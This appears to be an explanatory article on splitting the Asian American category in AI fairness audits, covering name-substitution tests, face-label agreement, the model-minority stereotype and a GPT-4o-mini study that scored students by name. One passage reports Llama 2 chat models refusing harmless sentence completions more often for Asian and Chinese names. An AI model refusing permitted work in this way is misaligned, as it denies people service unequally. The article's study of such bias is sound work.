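# Separating Asian American groups in AI fairness evaluations

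## The Asian category and how fairness evaluations use it

A fairness evaluation tests whether an AI system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people. Evaluations that compare racial groups in the United States usually use census categories, which put everyone of Asian origin, from Pakistani to Japanese, in one group. An AI system may treat people within that group differently. In *Name of Thrones* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2025), the language model GPT-4o-mini scored students by name. It scored Chinese names highest of five groups and Thai names lowest, so an average for "Asian" names would not have represented either group.

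The usual proposed fix is disaggregation, which means reporting results separately for each subgroup in the pooled category. Subgroups can be defined by region (East, South or Southeast Asia) or by nationality (such as Filipino or Korean).

### Who the category covers

The United States had 26.8 million Asian residents in 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Asian American and Pacific Islander Heritage Month* (2026). Six national groups account for most of them. Pew Research Center gives these shares for 2023:

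| National group | Region | Share of US Asians |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | East Asia | 22% |
| Indian | South Asia | 21% |
| Filipino | Southeast Asia | 19% |
| Vietnamese | Southeast Asia | 9% |
| Korean | East Asia | 8% |
| Japanese | East Asia | 7% |
| All others | mixed | 19% |

The column adds up to more than 100% because Pew counted a person of Chinese and Filipino descent under both. "Chinese" leaves out people who identify only as Taiwanese.

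East Asian normally covers people with origins in China, Taiwan, Japan, Korea or Mongolia. South Asian covers India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Nepal, Sri Lanka and their smaller neighbors, and Southeast Asian covers the countries from Myanmar to Indonesia and the Philippines. Adding up the six large groups by region gives about 37% East Asian, 28% Southeast Asian and 21% South Asian, or very roughly 10 million, 7.5 million and 5.6 million people. The Southeast and South Asian figures are probably too low, since most of the smaller groups, such as Pakistani, Cambodian, Hmong and Thai, come from those regions.

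People disagree about where to draw these borders. In September 2023 AsAmNews, a news site covering Asian American communities, reported that new census data covered 41 Asian groups, 18 more than in 2010. The Census Bureau had moved Kazakhs and several other Central Asian groups from White to Asian. It also classified the Hmong as East Asian, over objections from Hmong communities, who consider themselves Southeast Asian. So two evaluators could both report a "Southeast Asian" result when only one of them includes Hmong people.

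Most people in the category also don't use its name for themselves. In a 2023 Pew survey of about 7,000 Asian adults, only 16% called themselves Asian American, and most preferred their specific ethnicity (Connecticut Public, *5 things to know about a major new Pew poll of Asians*, 2023). This doesn't settle which category an evaluator should use, because an employer can reject someone for being Asian even if she thinks of herself as Korean.

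### Where the category came from

*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) traces the category "Asian Pacific Islander" to the late 1960s, when activists inspired by the Black civil rights movement set out to form a political alliance among previously separate groups. In 1977 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets statistical standards for federal agencies, adopted a version of the category in a directive with five standard groups, one of them "Asian and Pacific Islanders". *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) describes how the scheme then spread to large corporations, schools and nonprofits.

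The 1990 census used the combined category "Asian or Pacific Islander". In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget split it into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander" and let people report more than one race. It revised the standard again in 2024. Wang and colleagues also list the combined category for the 2000 census, which seems inconsistent with the 1997 split, but they are right that analysts still often merge the two groups.

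There is no particular reason to expect a category with this history to be uniform. Wang and colleagues point out that groups formed around a shared hardship, rather than a shared trait, sometimes vary the most internally. Their example is disability, and the 1960s coalition fits the description just as well.

### What an evaluation compares

"Bias" means different things depending on what the evaluator compares.

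Some evaluations compare the average scores a model gives each group when it grades essays or rates job applicants. Usually there is no correct score to check against, so a gap suggests bias only because the evaluator has kept everything except the group the same.

Other evaluations compare how often the system selects people from each group. The usual statistic is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest group selection rate. If a résumé screener advances 24% of Asian applicants and 30% of White applicants, the group with the highest rate, the ratio for Asian applicants is 0.8. Selection can magnify small differences in scores. If only the top-ranked candidate gets an interview, a consistent gap of a fraction of a point can determine who gets it every time.

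When the real outcome later becomes known, evaluators can compare accuracy across groups. For example, a medical risk score estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack, and the patient later has one or doesn't. Two groups can fairly have different average scores because their real risks may differ, so evaluators check whether errors fall more heavily on one group. Hanna and colleagues describe several formal versions of this criterion. Equalized odds requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group. Calibration requires that people with the same predicted risk have the outcome equally often, whatever their group.

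Findings from one of these settings don't automatically apply to another. Evidence that a model gives lower grades to work with Thai names doesn't show that it mispredicts heart disease in Thai patients. Similarly, an accurate risk score is little evidence of who would get through a résumé screen.

### The name-substitution test

Most of the evidence on how language models treat Asian subgroups comes from tests that change only a person's name. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had already used this method in a 2004 field experiment, which found that résumés with White-sounding names drew 50% more calls for interviews than those with stereotypically Black names.

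Wei, Carvalho and Stamper (2024), in *Uncovering Name-Based Biases in Large Language Models Through Simulated Trust Game*, document their version in unusual detail, which makes it a good worked example. They tested Llama2-13B, Mistral-7B and Phi-2, all small open models, on a game in which an investor decides how much money to pass to a trustee. The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose the groups. Wei and colleagues used five races (Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American, White) and two genders.
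2. Find names that signal each group. They started from the 162,253 surnames in the 2010 census file, which gives the racial makeup of the people with each surname. Picking the surnames with the highest $\Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{name})$ gives distinctive names that may be very rare. They ranked instead by $\Pr(\text{name} \mid \text{race})$, which is proportional to $\Pr(\text{race} \mid \text{name}) \cdot \Pr(\text{name})$ and so rewards names that are both distinctive and common.
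3. Check that the model reads the names as intended. They asked each model whether statements such as "Mr. Johnson is African American" were true or false, then kept the 17 surnames per gender and race that the model placed most decisively.
4. Write a template with a slot for the name. In theirs, the investor has $10, the trustee has $2, and a banker triples whatever the investor passes on. The prompt breaks off just before the amount.
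5. Run the template with every name and record the output. They took the model's probabilities for each whole number from 0 to 10 and used the mean, across 272 pairings of investor and trustee for each combination of groups.
6. Compare the group averages.

Because the wording stays fixed, a consistent gap between groups has to come from the names. The gap could still depend on one particular wording, so careful audits repeat the test with many templates. *What's in a Name?*, an audit of GPT-4 and other models, used 42 templates covering situations such as negotiating to buy a car. Across the templates, the models gave systematically worse advice when the name was common among racial minorities or women.

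The test depends heavily on step 2, in which someone decides which names stand for "Asian". Readers of the final average rarely see the list.

### Who has counted as Asian

The next few examples date from 2021 to 2024 and use models that are long out of date. They are included as a history of how researchers filled in the category.

In the trust-game study, step 3 had a side effect. Each model helped choose its own names, so each ended up with its own idea of who is Asian. Phi-2's list mixes Zheng, Singh, Rahman and Thai, and ten of its 34 entries are South Asian surnames. The list for Llama2-13B has one South Asian entry, Gandhi, among mostly Chinese and Vietnamese names with a few Japanese ones. Mistral-7B's is mostly Vietnamese. Aquino, on the Llama list, is the only recognizably Filipino surname on any of the three, although Filipinos are about a fifth of Asian Americans. (Many Filipinos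 have Spanish surnames, and common ones such as Santos, Reyes and Cruz went into the Hispanic pool.)

This was a reasonable way to make sure that each model recognized the names, and Wei and colleagues were not trying to study Asian subgroups. But it changes what their "Asian" results mean. With White male investors, for instance, Phi-2 showed no significant gender difference among Asian trustees, but the surnames used for that test were mostly Chinese and South Asian. Those used for Mistral-7B were largely Vietnamese. A difference between the two models' results could therefore come from the models or from the name lists, and we can't tell which from the averages.

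In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) put Chinese names in a separate group from Asian names. They gave Meta's Llama 2 chat models harmless unfinished sentences, such as one about a person getting into a plane, and counted how often the models refused to complete them. The Asian group consists of Tanaka, Nguyen, Kaito and Hang, and the Chinese group consists of Li, Wang, Yì and Zhòng. There is no South Asian group. They took these categories from ToxiGen, an existing dataset of hateful statements, and acknowledge that the categories are broad and mix nationalities with ethnicities. The smallest model refused about 7% of prompts with Asian or Chinese surnames and the largest refused 40%, compared with 2% and 26% for White names. Refusals also varied widely between names within a group, with Nguyen drawing more than rarer names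 such as Zhòng. Because each group has only four names, a single name can change its result considerably.

Face datasets have a related problem because the person labeling a photograph decides who is Asian. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, compared four datasets used to test the fairness of face-analysis systems. All four sort faces into Black, White, East Asian and South Asian, or equivalent categories. One also had a Southeast Asian label, which Khan and Fu merged into Asian so that the categories matched. They trained one classifier on each dataset to learn how that dataset labels faces, then showed all four classifiers the same faces. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

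The classifiers agreed fairly well on who is Asian (0.73) and less well on who is South Asian (0.645). The second label is hard to pin down even in principle. If it means India, its edge is a political border; if it means the subcontinent, it takes in people from northeast India whom many annotators would call East Asian. The biggest gaps appeared when Khan and Fu collected photographs of specific ethnic groups:

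| Group | Faces | Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The samples are small, so a slight difference between two groups would mean little, but the gap between Korean and Filipino faces is much harder to attribute to chance. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets encode a stereotype of an Asian face, which Koreans match and Filipinos often don't. Another possible explanation is that each dataset happened to contain different faces. To check this, they split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each. For three of the four datasets, classifiers trained on the same dataset agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different datasets did, despite having far less training data. This points to conflicting labeling rules rather than differences in which faces were included.

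More recent studies have started to split the category, though not always by region. *Prestige over merit* (2025), an audit of how language models review scientific papers, used "Asian American", Chinese and Indian names as three separate groups, which separates Americans from foreign scholars more than it separates East from South Asia. National labels can also hide differences. In *Characterizing Bias* (2025), most of the language models tested chose Taiwanese names more often than Mainland Chinese names from a list of 20 candidates, even when the gender balance was matched.

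### Race as a variable with a handful of values

Hanna and colleagues described the underlying habit in 2020, writing that fairness research treats race as a "single dimensional variable that can take on a handful of values". Researchers take those values from whatever form or dataset is available, then treat the groups as mathematically interchangeable. One example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, which is probably the best-known dispute in the field. It drew on records from a Florida county that sorted people into six racial groups, one of them Asian. Hanna and colleagues asked one of the journalists who had analyzed the data, but he didn't know how the county assigned people to those groups.

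Part of this critique supports disaggregation, since a handful of racial categories is too few. But splitting one Asian group into ten only partly answers the critique, because race is still treated as a single variable. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to ask which aspect of race matters in the system they are studying. The race a person identifies with, the box they tick on a form and the race a stranger assigns them can all differ, and each suits different questions. Strangers use surnames to guess a person's race, so varying surnames makes sense in a study of workplace or housing discrimination, but a surname is a poor guide to how people see themselves. Hanna and colleagues also reject replacing racial categories with ones that an algorithm finds in the data, arguing that people would read the new categories as race anyway.

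Practitioners still have to decide how finely to split the category. Wang and colleagues tested this on 2018 census data from California, with models predicting income and travel time to work. They trained the same algorithms three times, with Asians and Pacific Islanders labeled as one group, as two, or as more than ten (Hmong, Cambodian, Asian Indian and so on). Each time, they measured the largest gap between any two of the finest groups in the true positive rate, which is roughly how often the model recognizes people who do have the outcome.

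Training on the most detailed labels often didn't give the best results, even though the evaluation used those same labels. The smallest gap on the travel-time task, 0.03, came from an algorithm trained with only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit when groups are small, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from being treated as one. They therefore recommend choosing training labels by experiment. For evaluation, they recommend using the finest groups the data allow, putting error bars on the small ones, and also reporting results for the larger group.

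## The model-minority stereotype and the groups it leaves out

The model-minority stereotype is the belief that Asian Americans as a whole are unusually capable, hard-working and successful. It matters for fairness evaluations because language models learn from written text, and American journalists and scholars have repeated or disputed this belief since the 1960s. A model that learned the stereotype might or might not treat a Korean applicant and a Hmong applicant alike.

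### From Japanese Americans to all Asian Americans

The earliest versions of the stereotype each praised a single nationality. In January 1966, the New York Times Magazine ran "Success Story: Japanese American Style", an article by the sociologist William Petersen. The US government had interned Japanese Americans two decades earlier, and Petersen credited their recovery to cultural resilience, which he thought had saved them from the fate of "problem minorities". That December, US News and World Report ran a similar article about Chinese Americans, which also made an argument about public spending on other groups. According to *Model Minority*, an encyclopedia entry on the term, the article's opening contrasted proposals to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on Black Americans and other minorities with the claim that "the nation's 300,000 Chinese Americans are moving ahead on their own."

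Neither article could have described today's Asian American population, because most of it hadn't arrived yet. Asians were still less than 1% of the US population in 1970, according to *Presumed Competent* (2024), a review by Lee, Goyette and colleagues of research on Asian Americans in education and work. Writers later extended the claim about two East Asian groups to all Asian Americans anyway. In the 1980s The New Republic ran *The Triumph of Asian-Americans* with the subtitle "America's greatest success story", and in 1987 Time ran a cover story on Asian American "whiz kids", according to the broadcaster VOA.

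*The Racial Triangulation of Asian Americans* (1999), an influential critique by the political scientist Claire Jean Kim, describes how Asian Americans have been positioned relative to both White and Black Americans along two dimensions. On the first, relative valorization, White Americans ranked Chinese immigrants, and later other Asians, as smarter and more diligent than Black people. On the second, civic ostracism, they treated Asians as permanently foreign. Kim sees the model-minority stereotype as an extension of the first pattern, and traces Chinese exclusion and the wartime internment to the second. The same person can face both patterns. For example, an interviewer might assume that a candidate is good at math and also ask where she is really from.

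In *The Marginalized “Model” Minority*, Xu and Lee tested the theory with the General Social Survey, a long-running national opinion survey. They examined how respondents rated Asians relative to Black and White people on each dimension. The two dimensions described the answers better than a single racial ranking did, although some of the theory's predictions failed.

Kim's historical evidence starts with Chinese immigrants, but the theory is supposed to hold across Asian ethnicities, according to a summary in INSIGHT Into Diversity's *Creating a new vision for Asian American empowerment and belonging* (2022). Recent survey data give this some support. Zang and Collitt (2026), in *Praise can be a prison*, report a 2025 survey that asked people whether others regularly assumed they were skilled, intelligent, quiet or soft-spoken. About 51% of Asian Americans said yes, and no other racial group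 exceeded 33%. Within the Asian category the figures were:

| Group | Regularly meet these assumptions |
|---|---|
| South Asian | 61% |
| Southeast Asian | 51% |
| Chinese | 47% |
| Other East Asian | 39% |

This is nearly the opposite of what the stereotype's history would suggest. It may be partly because the measure combines competence with quietness. A South Asian man whom strangers take for an engineer and a Korean man whom they take for shy would both count, even though the two assumptions could have opposite effects on a promotion.

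The same survey asked people other than Chinese Americans whether they agreed that Chinese Americans' economic success is an example to other minorities and that Chinese Americans are law-abiding. Of the 42% who agreed with both statements, 40% thought Chinese Americans face little or no discrimination, compared with 27% of the other respondents. Zang and Collitt interpret this to mean that the stereotype hides discrimination, but people who already believe there is little discrimination may find the two statements easier to accept.

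Many people encounter the model-minority stereotype without knowing the term. In Pew Research Center's 2022–23 survey of Asian adults, 55% had never heard the term "model minority", but about six in ten had faced stereotypical assumptions, such as that they were well off or good at school, the public broadcaster GPB reported. Indian Americans were especially unlikely to know the term, according to VOA. Among respondents who knew it, about four in ten said it was a bad thing.

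### Income, poverty and education by national group

The pooled averages do fit the stereotype. In 2023 the median household headed by an Asian person had an income of $105,600, compared with $75,500 for US households overall, according to Pew Research Center's *Key facts about Asians in the U.S.* About 56% of Asians aged 25 and over had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% of all US-born people. But Indian-headed households had a median income of $151,200, and three Southeast Asian groups were well below the Asian median. The figures in this table come from Pew fact sheets, *Facts about Hmong in the U.S.*, *Facts about Cambodians in the U.S.* and a third on Burmese Americans:

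| Group | Median household income | Median earnings, full-time workers | In poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Asians | $105,600 | $75,000 | 10% |
| Hmong | $85,700 | $48,000 | 14% |
| Cambodian | $83,200 | $50,100 | 13% |
| Burmese | $67,600 | $41,400 | 21% |

Household income makes Hmong and Cambodian Americans look better off than individual earnings do. Both groups have household incomes above the national median, probably because more earners share each household. But a typical full-time Hmong worker earns about a third less than a typical full-time Asian worker. Only 26% of Hmong adults and 22% of Cambodian adults over 25 have a bachelor's degree.

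The National Community Reinvestment Coalition, a nonprofit, has more recent figures for some of the larger groups. Its *Racial Wealth Snapshot Series* puts the median for all Asian households at $121,700, so its amounts aren't directly comparable with those in the table. The Indian median is $165,721. The Chinese median, $108,626, is below the Asian median, although many people associate the stereotype with Chinese Americans. About 53% of Filipino Americans have a degree. Their poverty rate in 2022 was 7%, close to the Indian rate of 6%, according to Pew Research Center. Among Vietnamese Americans, 59% of US-born adults have a degree, compared with 29% of immigrants.

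Splitting the category by region would remove only some of this variation. Indian and Bangladeshi Americans are both South Asian, but the Bangladeshi median income is $76,365, less than half the Indian one. NCRC also cites a 2016 study of Los Angeles that found median household wealth of $592,000 for Japanese Americans and $23,400 for Korean Americans, both East Asian groups. Incomes also vary within national groups. The ratio of top-tenth to bottom-tenth household incomes is 19.2 among Chinese Americans and 9.8 among Indian Americans, though the two ratios were nearly equal in 1980.

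A pooled average can therefore misrepresent a community even when every number is correct. Minnesota has a large Hmong population. In 2022, the state's Asian residents had the highest median household income of any racial group there, more than $93,000, but their poverty rate of 11.8% was also above the state average of 9.6%. A reader asked the local news site Sahan Journal how this was possible. The figures can both be true if the group includes many well-paid professionals and many poor families.

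Some commonly cited figures on the poorest groups are also out of date. Pew Research Center's *Economic characteristics of U.S. Hmong population, 2015* reports a Hmong poverty rate of 28.3%, twice the current rate. Since then, the rate has also fallen from 19.1% to 13% for Cambodian Americans and from 35% to 21% for Burmese Americans. The exact numbers depend on the dataset, and another Pew analysis puts the 2022 poverty rate at 17% for Hmong Americans and 19% for Burmese Americans. Treating Hmong Americans as uniformly poor in an evaluation would also stereotype them.

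### Why the groups differ

The sociologists Jennifer Lee and Min Zhou attribute much of the pattern to who was able to immigrate. The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965 ended national-origin quotas and gave preference to people with professional skills, relatives of US residents, and refugees. Lee and Zhou call the resulting groups *hyperselected*, meaning that the immigrants are more likely to have a college degree than both people in the country they left and people in the United States. Indian immigrants are the extreme case, as Lee and colleagues report that about 79% have a degree, compared with 8% of people in India. Of the five largest Asian groups, Chinese, Indian, Filipino and Korean immigrants are hyperselected, while Vietnamese immigrants are not.

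One detail in NCRC's figures supports this account. In most Asian groups, US-born householders have higher incomes than immigrants, as one might expect from people who grew up speaking English. Among Indian Americans it is the other way around, with $156,000 for households headed by immigrants and $120,200 for those headed by someone born in the US. This is what one would predict if skilled-worker visas were selecting people who already had high earning power. (Age differences probably contribute as well, because US-born Asians are much younger on average.)

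Vietnamese, Cambodian, Hmong and Laotian refugees began arriving in large numbers in the late 1970s. The first wave was typically well educated, but later arrivals had considerably less education. *Postsecondary Education Attainment of Hmong Americans* (Xiong, 2023) reports that only 4.9% of Hmong Americans over 25 had a bachelor's degree in 1990. That share has since risen to 26% and poverty has fallen, which suggests that much of the original gap came from the circumstances of arrival.

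But refugee origins can't be the whole explanation, because the children of refugees differ in education too. US-born Vietnamese Americans are slightly more likely than Asians overall to have a degree, compared with only 31% of US-born Hmong adults and 31% of US-born Cambodian adults who have one. The educated first wave of Vietnamese refugees may have given later arrivals help that the Hmong didn't have. Lee and Zhou describe a similar process among Chinese and Korean Americans, whose communities set up tutoring and test preparation, sometimes free, that poorer families could use too.

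Cultural explanations go back to Petersen, and there is decent evidence for a modest version. Lee and colleagues find across several studies that Asian American families tend to believe more strongly than White families that effort leads to success at school, and that their educational ambitions depend less on income. Selective immigration alone doesn't predict the weaker link between ambition and income. But these beliefs may not come from Asia. Another explanation, relative functionalism, is that parents emphasize school because they expect bias in careers that depend on connections and see exams as fairer.

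The stronger version, which credits Confucian tradition, fits the national figures badly. Indian Americans have the highest income of the large groups, but India has no Confucian tradition. Vietnam has one, but Vietnamese immigrants have relatively few degrees. Selection seems to explain most of the ranking of national groups. Beliefs about effort seem more useful for explaining why Asian children from poorer families often outperform White children from families with similar incomes.

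### How teachers and other people judge Asian Americans

Psychologists have measured the stereotype most directly in schools. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Harriet Tenenbaum and Martin Ruck combined earlier studies of what US teachers expect from students of different races. Teachers had the highest expectations for Asian American students, about 0.17 standard deviations above their expectations for White students. Their expectations were 0.25 standard deviations lower for Black students than for White students, and 0.46 lower for Latino students.

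Higher expectations of Asian students aren't necessarily biased if those students do get higher marks. In 2022, Ying Shi and Maria Zhu compared students with similar standardized test scores and found that teachers still rated Asian students above White ones, even after adjusting for class, absences and whether the student was born abroad. They also found that having a single Asian student in a classroom made teachers rate Black and Hispanic students lower relative to White students with similar scores. This resembles Kim's relative valorization, in which White Americans praise Asians by comparison with another group. High expectations may also improve students' performance, an effect that Lee and Zhou call stereotype promise.

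These averages treat Asian students as one group, but there is reason to doubt that teachers do. In a 2007 review of research on Vietnamese, Cambodian, Hmong and Lao students, Bic Ngo and Stacey Lee found that the press portrayed Southeast Asian youth both as hard-working high achievers and as dropouts who join gangs. If teachers hold both images, they could expect more or less of a Hmong student than of a White student, and a pooled average wouldn't show which.

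Outside school, the standard framework is the stereotype content model, which Susan Fiske, Amy Cuddy and colleagues developed in the early 2000s. It describes stereotypes by how warm (friendly and well-intentioned) and how competent (capable) people think a group is. American respondents tended to rate Asians high on competence and low on warmth, a combination the model associates with envy. Lee and colleagues conclude that Americans apply much the same combination to Asian Americans whatever their national origin or birthplace.

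The stereotypes differ more than the two ratings show. In the studies that Lee and colleagues review, people described East Asian men as shy, passive and uncreative, but foreign-born South Asian men as hostile and aggressive. Both descriptions imply low warmth, but only the first makes someone sound unsuited to giving orders. People also saw Asian American women as docile and the least fit for leadership, regardless of their experience or behavior.

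### Leadership and the bamboo ceiling

The bamboo ceiling is the under-representation of Asian Americans in leadership relative to their education and professional employment. Lu, Nisbett and Morris (2020), in *Why East Asians but not South Asians are underrepresented in leadership positions*, argue that it applies to East Asians but not to South Asians. Their nine studies, with 11,030 participants, used records of chief executives, company surveys, student elections and experiments.

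From 2010 to 2017, S&P 500 companies had an average of 2.82 South Asian CEOs per million South Asians in the United States. The equivalent rates were 1.92 for White people and 0.59 for East Asians, according to Somers in *A cultural clue to why East Asians are kept from US C-suites*, an article from the business school where Lu teaches. If the two Asian groups were equal in size, pooling them would give a rate of 1.7, which is close to the White rate but far from the rate for either Asian group. There were probably fewer than 25 South and East Asian CEOs at a time, so a few appointments could change the comparison noticeably.

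Lu and colleagues then compared three possible causes:

- **Prejudice.** They asked 470 MBA students whether others treated them unfairly because of their ethnicity. They also asked 339 non-Asian Americans how comfortable they would be with a South or East Asian person as a neighbor, an officemate or a sibling's date. The non-Asian respondents showed more prejudice toward South Asians, which is the wrong direction to explain the gap. (These surveys predate the rise in anti-East Asian hostility during the Covid-19 pandemic.)
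- **Motivation.** More than 1,700 East and South Asian employees of large companies reported equally high motivation at work, and in another survey East Asian, South Asian and White MBA students were equally interested in leadership careers.
- **Assertiveness.** East Asians scored lower than South Asians and White people on items such as speaking up to share one's views. Accounting for this difference reduced the leadership gap in study after study.

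They conclude from this that East Asian norms of communication clash with American expectations of leaders. But some of the assertiveness scores came from other people. Raters who expect East Asians to be quiet may give them lower scores for the same behavior, so the scores would partly measure the stereotype. *Sino-India difference in collectivism and its association with cultural heritage concerning argumentation* provides some support from outside the United States. It also reports lower assertiveness among Chinese than Indian participants, by about a third of a standard deviation.

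In later work by the same team, which Lee and colleagues review, East Asian students at US law and business schools got lower grades than White students in courses that reward class participation, such as leadership and strategy. The gap shrank when classes moved to Zoom. This fits the assertiveness account, but the studies didn't control for where students had gone to college, so some of the gap might reflect foreign undergraduate education instead.

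Cao and Zhang (2024), in *A study on why foreign-born East Asians but not US-born East Asians*, think the important division is birthplace. They reanalyzed one of the original datasets, in which MBA students nominated classmates as leaders:

| Group | Mean nominations, US-born | Mean nominations, foreign-born |
|---|---|---|
| East Asian | 2.95 | 0.94 |
| South Asian | 7.09 | 3.25 |
| White | 3.66 | 3.46 |

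After adjustment for age, personality and assertiveness, foreign-born East Asians received about half as many nominations as comparable foreign-born White students. US-born East Asians received slightly more than US-born White students, a difference within the range of chance. The adjusted results also weaken the original explanation, because something other than assertiveness was lowering foreign-born East Asians' nominations.

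Cao and Zhang's second dataset, Fortune magazine's lists of leaders under 40, is much weaker evidence. The earlier lists contained nine US-born Asians (five East Asian and four South Asian), which is too small a sample to reliably reveal a difference.

Census data show that birthplace does not explain the leadership gap. In *New Evidence on the Underrepresentation of Asian Americans in Leadership Positions*, Zhu (2023) studied only men born in the United States, including about 43,000 Asian men. The Asian men were 2.8 percentage points less likely to work in management than White men of similar age, education and location, against a baseline of about 10%. For top executive jobs, the gap was more than half the baseline. The Asian men were just as likely to hold well-paid jobs outside leadership, so the barrier seems specific to leadership roles.

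Zhu also included Southeast Asians, whom Lu and colleagues had left out. East and Southeast Asian men were both under-represented, while South Asian men did about as well as White men. Comparing only East and South Asians would therefore miss a second affected group. The conflict with Cao and Zhang may come from the samples, since students voting for classmates at one elite business school are quite different from the US workforce. Youth doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Zhu controlled for age.

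A cultural explanation fits least well with Zhu's finding that South Asian men in the 1990 census were less likely than both White and East Asian men to be in leadership jobs. If a tradition of debate makes South Asians good candidates for American leadership, it should have helped then too. Many South Asian men in 1990 were probably recent immigrants, which might have masked the advantage, but the later reversal suggests that opportunities or employers' perceptions changed as well.

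Lee and colleagues suggest that South Asian men may escape the assumption that they are shy because most Americans picture East Asians when they hear "Asian". The 2025 survey fits this explanation only if the assumptions South Asians encounter are mostly about competence rather than quietness. Not every study finds a ceiling. One in the same review found that US-born Asian men in government were at least as likely to be managers as comparable White men.

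### Predictions for a model trained on human text

A language model's training text includes magazine success stories, criticism of those stories, statistics on national groups and ordinary remarks about coworkers. This research suggests at least three ways a model could treat Asian names as a result.

One possibility is that the model learned the stereotype in its broadest form, so that any name it recognized as Asian would raise its estimate of a person's ability. Hmong and Thai names would then benefit about as much as Chinese ones. The teacher studies support this possibility, as does the finding that all the Asian subgroups in the 2025 survey regularly encountered the stereotype. In this case, a pooled Asian category would lose little information, though the model would still be biased.

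A second possibility is that a model rates Asian American names high on competence but low on leadership, consistent with the stereotype content model and the bamboo ceiling. The same names would then do well when the model graded a math exam and badly when it recommended a manager. Researchers have since looked for this pattern in language models. Leadership scores would be lower for every subgroup if the model followed the broad stereotype, but lower only for East and Southeast Asian names, and not South Asian ones, if it followed the employment data.

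The model might instead associate each nationality with its own level of ability or status, since text about Vietnamese people differs from text about Indian people. GPT-4o-mini's ranking, which put Chinese names first and Thai names last, seems to fit this explanation better than it fits a uniform advantage. But it isn't obvious which order to expect. A ranking based on household income would put Indian names at the top and Burmese names near the bottom, while one based on the older magazine stories would favor Japanese and Chinese names.

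These patterns can also occur together, since a model could rank some nationalities above others and still rate all of them lower on leadership. To tell the patterns apart, an evaluator needs at least two kinds of task, one about ability and one about leadership, and several nationalities from each region. If the only East Asian names were Chinese and the only South Asian names were Indian, the evaluator couldn't distinguish a regional difference from a difference between two countries.

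## Scoring students by name with GPT-4o-mini

A model that had learned the broad model-minority stereotype would favor Thai names as well as Chinese ones. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini to use a student's first name and surname to predict their math score, pay and chances of becoming a chief executive. They published the results in July 2025 at a workshop on language technology in education.

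GPT-4o-mini is a small model that OpenAI released in 2024. It was one of the latest models when the experiment ran, but it is now several generations old. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested current models for bias, used GPT-5.6 Terra as its OpenAI model. The results therefore cover only one older model, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Names, prompts and averages

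The experiment covered five groups: Chinese, Indian, Thai, White and Hispanic. For each group, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo collected 100 first names, half of them female, and 50 surnames. The names came from population databases and lists of delegates to academic and music competitions. Native speakers checked that each name was typical of its group, and the researchers dropped ambiguous ones. Pairing every first name with every surname gave 5,000 full names per group, or 25,000 in all. Combining the White first names with the surnames of the other four groups added 20,000.

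They left out Black names because many Black Americans have surnames of European origin, which don't distinguish them from White Americans. They also acknowledge that competition delegates tend to come from wealthier families. They expect this to affect every group about equally, though inequality differs between countries. Other researchers can't easily check, because the name lists are available only on request. (Some of the names are rare enough to identify real people.)

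The four prompts asked the model for:

- predicted math scores at school
- predicted scores on the AMC 10, a national math competition marked out of 150
- a suggested hourly salary for a research assistant internship
- a rating from 0 to 10 of how likely the student was to become a CEO.

All four told the model to answer only with numbers and without further context.

The analysis was a least-squares regression on group, gender and the interaction between them, which amounts to

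$$\text{score} = \alpha_g + \gamma_g \cdot \text{female} + \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha_g$ is the average for boys in group $g$ and $\gamma_g$ is the amount that a girl's name adds or subtracts. Because each group has its own $\alpha$ and its own $\gamma$, the regression simply returns the average score for each of the ten combinations of group and gender. To estimate how uncertain these averages were, they used a bootstrap with 1,000 replications. A bootstrap draws new datasets at random from the original one, recomputes the averages each time and measures how much they vary.

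### How the groups ranked

The averages for boys were:

| Group | School math | Competition (out of 150) | Hourly pay | CEO rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 | 135.6 | $20.40 | 7.7 |
| Indian | 85.6 | 128.4 | $20.10 | 7.1 |
| White | 84.7 | 133.9 | $20.10 | 7.2 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 | 122.9 | $18.50 | 6.2 |
| Thai | 79.2 | 113.2 | $17.90 | 5.6 |

Chinese names ranked first on every measure and Thai names ranked last. For example, the model predicted that a student named Siwakorn Khandhawit would score 22 points lower in the competition than one named Pengxi Wang, and 20 points lower than one named Sam Richardson. Indian names ranked above White names in school math but scored 5.5 points below them in the competition.

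Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo had started with five hypotheses, and the first three did badly:

1. **White names would get the highest academic and leadership predictions.** Chinese names beat them on both academic measures. The leadership result is less clear, because White girls got the highest CEO rating of all.
2. **All three Asian groups would come just behind White names.** The Chinese group was ahead, and the Thai group was last.
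3. **Hispanic names would do worst.** They came fourth among boys on every measure, ahead of Thai names.
4. **Girls would get higher academic predictions but lower pay.** This held for school math and mostly for pay, but not for the competition.
5. **A Western first name would help students with non-Western surnames.** It helped some groups and hurt others.

The last two hypotheses were easier to disprove in an earlier version of the paper, which Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo presented at another workshop that spring. In that version, the fourth hypothesis applied to all ethnicities and the fifth had no exceptions. The published July version adds that both effects might vary by group, which the results had already shown. The first three hypotheses are essentially the same in both versions, so their failure is more informative.

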